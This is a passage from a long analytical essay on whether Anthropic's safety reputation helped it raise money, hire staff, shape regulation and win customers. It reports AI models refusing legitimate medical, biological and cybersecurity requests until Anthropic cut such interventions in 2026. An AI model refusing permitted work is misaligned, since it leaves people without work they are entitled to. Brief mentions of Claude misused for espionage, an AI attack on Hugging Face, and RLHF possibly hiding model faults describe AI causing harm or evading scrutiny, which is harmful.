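Many in the safety movement also feel misled. They say Anthropic won early support by giving the impression that it would keep its models close to the most capable ones without overtaking them. How serious this complaint is depends on whether the company made a written commitment, stated an intention, or only gave an impression.

Nobody has produced a written commitment to stay behind the frontier. The nearest public document is Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023. In it the company said it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, because it did not want to hasten progress. But it warned that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on models far behind the frontier, where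 they could learn little about the worst risks.

Anthropic described its delay of the first Claude in similar terms. It prioritized using the model for safety research until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A reader could reasonably infer that Anthropic preferred not to be first. The company had stated an intention and acted on it, at some disadvantage to itself, but had not said how long the intention would last.

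The stronger assurances came in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a Series A investor, understood that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled discussing the subject with Amodei in October 2022 and coming away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. Nishad Singh of FTX, who took part in the Series B, reportedly had the same impression.

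Three similar recollections make a simple misunderstanding less likely, but they aren't fully independent. Branwen came forward after Moskovitz's view was known, and Singh's account reached the public second-hand. None of the three has published a record of Amodei's exact words.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version, Opus, beat competing models on most common benchmarks. That release is hard to reconcile with the policy Branwen described. Some employees answered that there had never been an explicit commitment, only something closer to the company's priorities at the time. Hubinger gave a fuller defence that month, explaining that the written commitments of the RSP had replaced the earlier approach of carefully judging each release.

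This is a reasonable defence of a change in strategy. A second-best lab can still release something dangerous, so a rule tied to a model's risks arguably protects people better than one tied to its ranking. But it doesn't explain why important backers believed the older rule was firm, or why they apparently had to learn of the change from a product launch. The new assurance also proved temporary, since Anthropic loosened the RSP in February 2026.

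Zarkesh wrote that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He joined after Claude 3, so he did not witness the early stages. The earlier aim of not accelerating the frontier no longer describes the company. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

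If Moskovitz and Singh invested partly because they expected Anthropic to hold back, its safety reputation helped raise money for a strategy it later abandoned. That would make it hard to defend the early investments by saying that the investors knew what they were funding, though it wouldn't prove that the field moved faster as a result.

### Risk talk as marketing

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the public underestimates AI, while a group of scholars who study its present harms has long worried that people overestimate it. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a technology company's boasts at face value and presents them as threats instead of promises. One of his examples was the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, in which former insiders said social media could control behaviour almost irresistibly.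 Advertising companies make much the same claim when they sell their services. Vinsel thought critics who repeat such claims help the companies and neglect more ordinary problems that people already have.

Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, but an AI company that warns about its own product is criticizing something it also sells. When it says a model might help to build a biological weapon, it is also saying that the model is remarkably capable.

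Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made this argument against the 2023 pause letter. In a reply written with two colleagues from their earlier paper on language models as "stochastic parrots", they said the letter exaggerated what the systems could do and distracted from harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. They treat people who predict doom and people who predict abundance as making the same sales pitch, because both say enormously powerful machines are on the way.

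In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru also traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of overlapping movements, including effective altruism, whose members both feared such AI and funded its development. Supporters of MIRI, which is part of the safety movement, would dispute almost everything else in that paper, but they too think fear of AI helped the labs raise money.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 shows why the suspicion took hold. In February 2019 the company withheld the full model, citing possible misuse, and received far more press attention than a text generator normally would. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could fairly say that it had not known in February that the harm it feared wouldn't appear. Dario Amodei helped lead the GPT-2 research.

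A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, so showing that Anthropic benefits from talk of danger doesn't show whether the danger exists. Better evidence comes from people with little to sell. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts found that the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly severe. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to slow the automation of AI development. The marketing theory's claim that the machines are unimpressive has also become harder to defend, because the models of 2026 did things that a mere text generator could not, including the attack on Hugging Face.

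Coxon's account also counts against the theory. He wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt", and that executives express more of it in private than to the press. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making its models sound powerful, though he told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI. Amodei's evasive answer to Cooper fits Coxon's description, because a chief executive who used extinction as an advertisement would be unlikely to play it down on national television.

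Anthropic's share prospectus is more ambiguous. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to Nolan. Such warnings could frighten some buyers and impress others. They also protect a company from shareholders who might later sue it for hiding risks, so they are weak evidence of the company's sincerity.

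Bender, Gebru and Hanna still have a point about attention. Politicians who spend a hearing on extinction may spend less time on surveillance or working conditions, even if every speaker is sincere. But someone can accept this complaint about priorities and still believe that frontier AI is dangerous.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that some warnings about AI are sincere and others cynical. He compared the people giving them to supporters of Prohibition in the United States, who included Baptists who thought alcohol was harmful and bootleggers who would profit from illegal sales. He cast some AI company leaders as bootleggers, who would gain if government rules protected a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source competition. Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he also has a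 commercial interest.

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. He repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. LeCun said people were using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

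The best-known version of this criticism came from the White House, in response to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs its policy work. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published on October 13, 2025, Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark wrote, people turn on the light and find real creatures that they don't fully understand. He called himself an optimist about technology who was also deeply afraid, and urged the public to demand more information from AI companies.

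David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. Sacks then denied that the government was targeting the company, and pointed out that the White House had approved Claude for use by federal agencies. He said his real objection was to Anthropic's efforts to bring in AI rules through Democratic states such as California.

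Amodei answered in a long statement on October 21. He listed areas in which Anthropic agreed with the administration and said that it preferred one federal standard to many state laws. He rejected the claim about start-ups, saying that harming them would make no commercial sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also said that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

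### Who would the rules burden?

The exemption is strong evidence against the simplest form of the charge. SB 53 places its most extensive requirements on companies that are both large and training the most powerful models, which means Anthropic and its main rivals. It does not ban anyone from releasing a model openly. A start-up would have to grow enormously before it faced the same requirements.

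Anthropic's positions on other bills don't fit a plan to burden small companies either. In 2024 it asked California legislators to weaken SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Among other things, it wanted the state to penalize companies for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards in advance. After winning many of its changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't formally endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Clark objected that New York's RAISE Act could expose smaller companies to heavy fines. The bill's sponsor replied that it covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing power for their largest models.

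Clark's objection was wrong about whom the bill covered, but a company trying to crush small rivals would not usually invent reasons to spare them. Anthropic behaved more like an ordinary large firm that wants light rules for itself, and on this point the safety critics have a better case than Andreessen or Sacks. Laws modelled on company frameworks also cost least to the company that wrote the first framework. This gives Anthropic an advantage over Google and Meta, though probably a small one given their size.

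A draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 raised the same concern. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices and that it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. Six weeks later, Amodei called for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been a compromise that Anthropic did not much like.

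If Anthropic set out to capture its regulators, it has had little success with the federal government. In its prospectus, the company describes a continuing fight with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude and warns investors that the fight could seriously damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. The dispute shows that Anthropic will accept political damage for some of its principles. It is weaker evidence about the motives behind the company's safety lobbying, because it concerns surveillance and autonomous weapons, not rules for frontier models.

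The export controls of June 2026 bear more directly on the charge. On June 12 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

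Andreessen had warned of a similar system, in which companies need official approval to sell their best models. He expected it to protect the companies that talked most about danger, yet Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its leading products. Large labs may still benefit in the long run if they can afford to negotiate with officials and newcomers can't.

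## What hiring and sales show

Anthropic's warnings about AI have lost it goodwill in Washington but may have helped it recruit. Its workforce grew from fewer than 200 people in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, according to *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025). The claim that Anthropic's safety reputation speeds it up is stronger if that reputation explains much of this growth, or of the sales that helped pay for it.

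### Who moves to Anthropic

The most quoted figures on hiring come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. Among people who had joined each lab at least two years earlier, SignalFire (2025) found that 80% were still at Anthropic at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio of moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1.

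SignalFire took its retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and don't always keep up to date. Anthropic's group covered people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and can't have had many more than 200 members. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind therefore amounts to perhaps four people, though the 13-point gap with OpenAI is harder to dismiss.

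The ratios also depend on the sizes of the labs. If a lab with 2,000 engineers and a lab with 250 each lost 1% of them to the other, about 20 people would move one way and two or three the other. The ratio would be 8 to 1, even though engineers at both labs were equally likely to switch. SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted for size, but it acknowledges that it expected some movement from DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team to a fashionable start-up.

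SignalFire (2026) published no new figures on retention or moves between labs. Zeki Data, a British firm, has more recent numbers. It used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Lab | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
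|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Fast growth by itself raises a lab's ratio of hires to departures, which is 22 to 1 at Anthropic. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, one that grows by 152% has to hire about 16 people for every person who leaves, while one that grows by 27% has to hire fewer than four. Growth alone could explain much of the gap between Anthropic's ratio and DeepMind's, whatever made Anthropic grow.

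Zeki also found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Meta drew almost as many as Anthropic despite having little reputation for safety.

### The reasons people give

Some researchers have named safety as their reason for moving. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month to continue that research. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also moved to Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work himself, though he also said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. He left Anthropic after about six months.

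Leike's case is the clearest, because he publicly criticized his old employer and went on doing the same kind of work. But he and Schulman were choosing where to do alignment research, so their moves don't show why an engineer who trains larger models, or a salesperson, would pick Anthropic.

SignalFire does not mention safety in its own explanation. It credits the freedom Anthropic gives researchers, its flexible working and its lack of office politics over titles, and adds that engineers like to work for companies whose products they admire. The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some long-serving staff also disliked DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to Google's products.

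In the summer of 2025 Meta offered enormous pay packages to researchers at rival labs. Amodei would not match them. According to OODAloop, he said a special raise would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached, and claimed that employees were staying anyway. Those who turned down that much money plainly valued something else about their job, which for many may have been their shares. Anthropic was worth $183 billion later that year and about eight times as much at its share offering. Employees could not have known in 2025 that its value would rise so much, but they could see how fast the company was growing.

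SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) found that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, compared with 95% of those offered jobs in sales or marketing. Salespeople may have accepted more often because they had fewer rival offers. Still, the figures don't suggest that the company depended on candidates drawn by its alignment research.

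Anthropic's safety reputation has probably most helped it hire safety researchers, especially in its early years, when they made up more of the staff. The effect is harder to see in the later hiring boom, which pay, shares and a successful product could explain on their own.

### Advice to worried engineers

People who fear AI and want to work on it often turn to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that grew out of effective altruism. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) answers that "it's complicated". The guide recommends some jobs that aim directly at preventing a catastrophe, such as alignment research, information security, some policy work and designing the rules for releasing models. It argues that these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole makes AI more dangerous.

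The guide is much more negative about the rest. Most jobs at a frontier lab speed up AI, including those in sales, fundraising and recruitment, and the guide advises readers to avoid them unless they trust the lab's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. This exception makes a safety reputation valuable, because a reader who trusts Anthropic might take a capabilities job there but refuse the same job at Meta.

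The guide also rejects a common excuse for taking such a job, that someone else would do it anyway. Labs don't choose perfectly, but the person they hire is probably better than the runner-up, and high salaries suggest that labs are short of talent. If that is right, a worried engineer who joins a lab speeds up the race more than the large number of applicants would suggest.

Critics within effective altruism think 80,000 Hours supplies staff for that race. Its job board has long advertised jobs at frontier labs, and some of these critics have asked it to stop. They argue that a lab will use its safety research to improve the next product, and that a respected safety team makes the rest of the company's work easier to excuse. They would rather see talented people join governments, outside evaluators or policy groups. 80,000 Hours replied that a listing is not an endorsement. After several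 safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, it limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work.

80,000 Hours writes in its guide that it has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk to try out for other roles. This supports the critics, because a lab can use its safety reputation to attract applicants worried about that risk and then put them to work on capabilities. The guide does not name the companies or say how often this happens.

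80,000 Hours has become slightly more cautious about the labs. Its 2023 summary said that "many roles" could do a lot to reduce risk, while the current one says "some". But 80,000 Hours is also directing more people towards AI in general. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026) announced that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. Its reason was that AI had advanced faster than expected, and four of the five models it named were versions of Claude.

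The organization discloses a tie to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is married to Daniela Amodei. That is a reason to read the advice carefully, though the guide states bluntly that a frontier lab could cause an existential catastrophe and that the lab's employees might contribute to it.

### The safety technique that helped to sell chatbots

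The guide's distinction between safety and capabilities work does not hold for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published an early version in 2017 with colleagues including Leike and Dario Amodei. They wanted to teach AI systems goals too complicated to write as a formula.

A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. RLHF usually corrects this in three steps:

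1. People write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's own answers, and a second model learns to predict those rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied these steps to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also somewhat less toxic when told to be respectful, but no less biased. The extra training took less than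 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI had therefore found a cheap way to make a model better behaved and much more useful. It used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year. 80,000 Hours writes that RLHF has helped people control models and has arguably sped up the field.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the speed-up was modest, because companies could have made useful chatbots with simpler methods, such as imitation alone. In his view, people would have underestimated their models for longer without RLHF, and progress might have come later but more abruptly. He also argued that researchers had to get the basic technique working before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a model whose work people can't check.

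Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano posted his defence, disagreed about the commercial effect. He thought RLHF was central to ChatGPT's success, which drew enormous investment into AI. Other critics object that RLHF rewards answers that look good to a rater, so it can hide a model's faults as well as correct them.

OpenAI's own experiment partly supports both sides. Raters clearly preferred a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate human answers to the original, as Christiano's argument would predict, but they liked the RLHF version better still. A popular chatbot would probably have appeared fairly soon without RLHF. It is unclear whether the better chatbot RLHF produced brought the investment boom forward by weeks or by a year.

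### Why companies buy Claude

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that it could lose enterprise customers if it lost its "safety-focused positioning". This warning is conditional and doesn't measure how many customers chose Claude because of the company's attitude to risk, though critics could take it as an admission that safety attracts customers. Anthropic also said in the prospectus that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

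"Safety" means different things to a buyer and to someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction. A bank wants a model that keeps its data confidential, follows instructions and doesn't make up figures. It may not care whether the developer would pause before building something more dangerous. Amodei told Kahn that these concerns overlap because "businesses value trust and reliability". Research into making models follow human intentions serves both.

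The best example of safety as a selling point comes from Salesforce, a business software company. Nick Johnston, who manages its technology partnerships, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, so Johnston is not neutral, but he was describing requests from customers in industries where a leak can be very expensive.

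Other companies in Kahn's article chose Claude because it did a particular job well:

- **Figma**, which makes design software, had built many of its early AI features with OpenAI's models but picked Claude for a tool that writes working apps.
- **Microsoft**, a major investor in OpenAI, found Claude better at spreadsheets and presentations.
- **Novo Nordisk** tested several models and built a system around Claude that cut the time needed to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes.

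Kahn concluded that Claude had been winning business customers largely through better performance, especially at coding.

Surveys of buyers give mixed evidence. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked companies why they had switched models. Security and safety came first, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. By mid-2025 Menlo reported that performance mattered most. "Security and safety" also includes ordinary worries about data leaks, so even the 2024 result is weak evidence that buyers wanted a company that feared superintelligence.

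Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which matters more for its estimates of market share. In 2025 Menlo estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. OpenAI disputed the figures and said it had more than a million business customers, while Anthropic claimed 300,000. Anthropic's lead was narrower in the figures that the two companies gave their own investors. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion in revenue from selling developers direct access to its models, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion.

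Anthropic took the lead later when measured by number of customers. It first passed OpenAI in April 2026 in data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). These sources all show Anthropic gaining on OpenAI, but they don't show why.

Anthropic's sales after Claude's technical lead slipped are more revealing. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this disappointing by the company's standards and blamed a run of unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and the terms on which Anthropic kept customers' data. If he is right, Anthropic's safety reputation did not protect it from the effects of a few months of weaker products.

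### When safeguards cost sales

As a safety measure, Anthropic had required businesses using its newest models to let it store their data so that it could watch for misuse. Customers objected to this requirement and to how often the models refused legitimate requests.

In September 2026 Anthropic gave way on both. It released updated models and said that its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often in cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company also introduced a way to monitor business use without storing customers' data. The same week, OpenAI announced that only trusted testers would at first get Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities, and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

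A lab can refuse fewer requests without weakening protection, because a more accurate filter can let a doctor's question through and still stop someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2024, when it said that earlier versions of Claude had often refused harmless requests and that Claude 3 would do so less. But customers clearly would not accept every precaution for the sake of a trusted supplier. A reputation for safety may help a lab win a contract, but the lab can still lose it if its safeguards get in the way of the customer's work.

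### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon, a large customer, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because those terms would have allowed mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said in February 2026 that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

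The direct loss was small. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, signed in 2025, was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of what the company earned in the third quarter of 2026. The label could do more damage by scaring off defence contractors and other cautious buyers. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data only two months later, so any wider loss was not large enough to stop its growth among businesses.

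Consumers seem to have approved of the refusal. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days that followed. This is some of the best evidence that a principled stand can attract users, because the rise came so soon after the refusal and Claude itself had not suddenly improved. But the dispute also gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity. A download chart doesn't show how many people kept using the app or paid for it, and most of the company's revenue comes from businesses.

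The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reported.

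Anthropic now tells investors that its views on safety are a political risk as well as an advantage. It warns in its prospectus that those views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

Hours after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department with models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.
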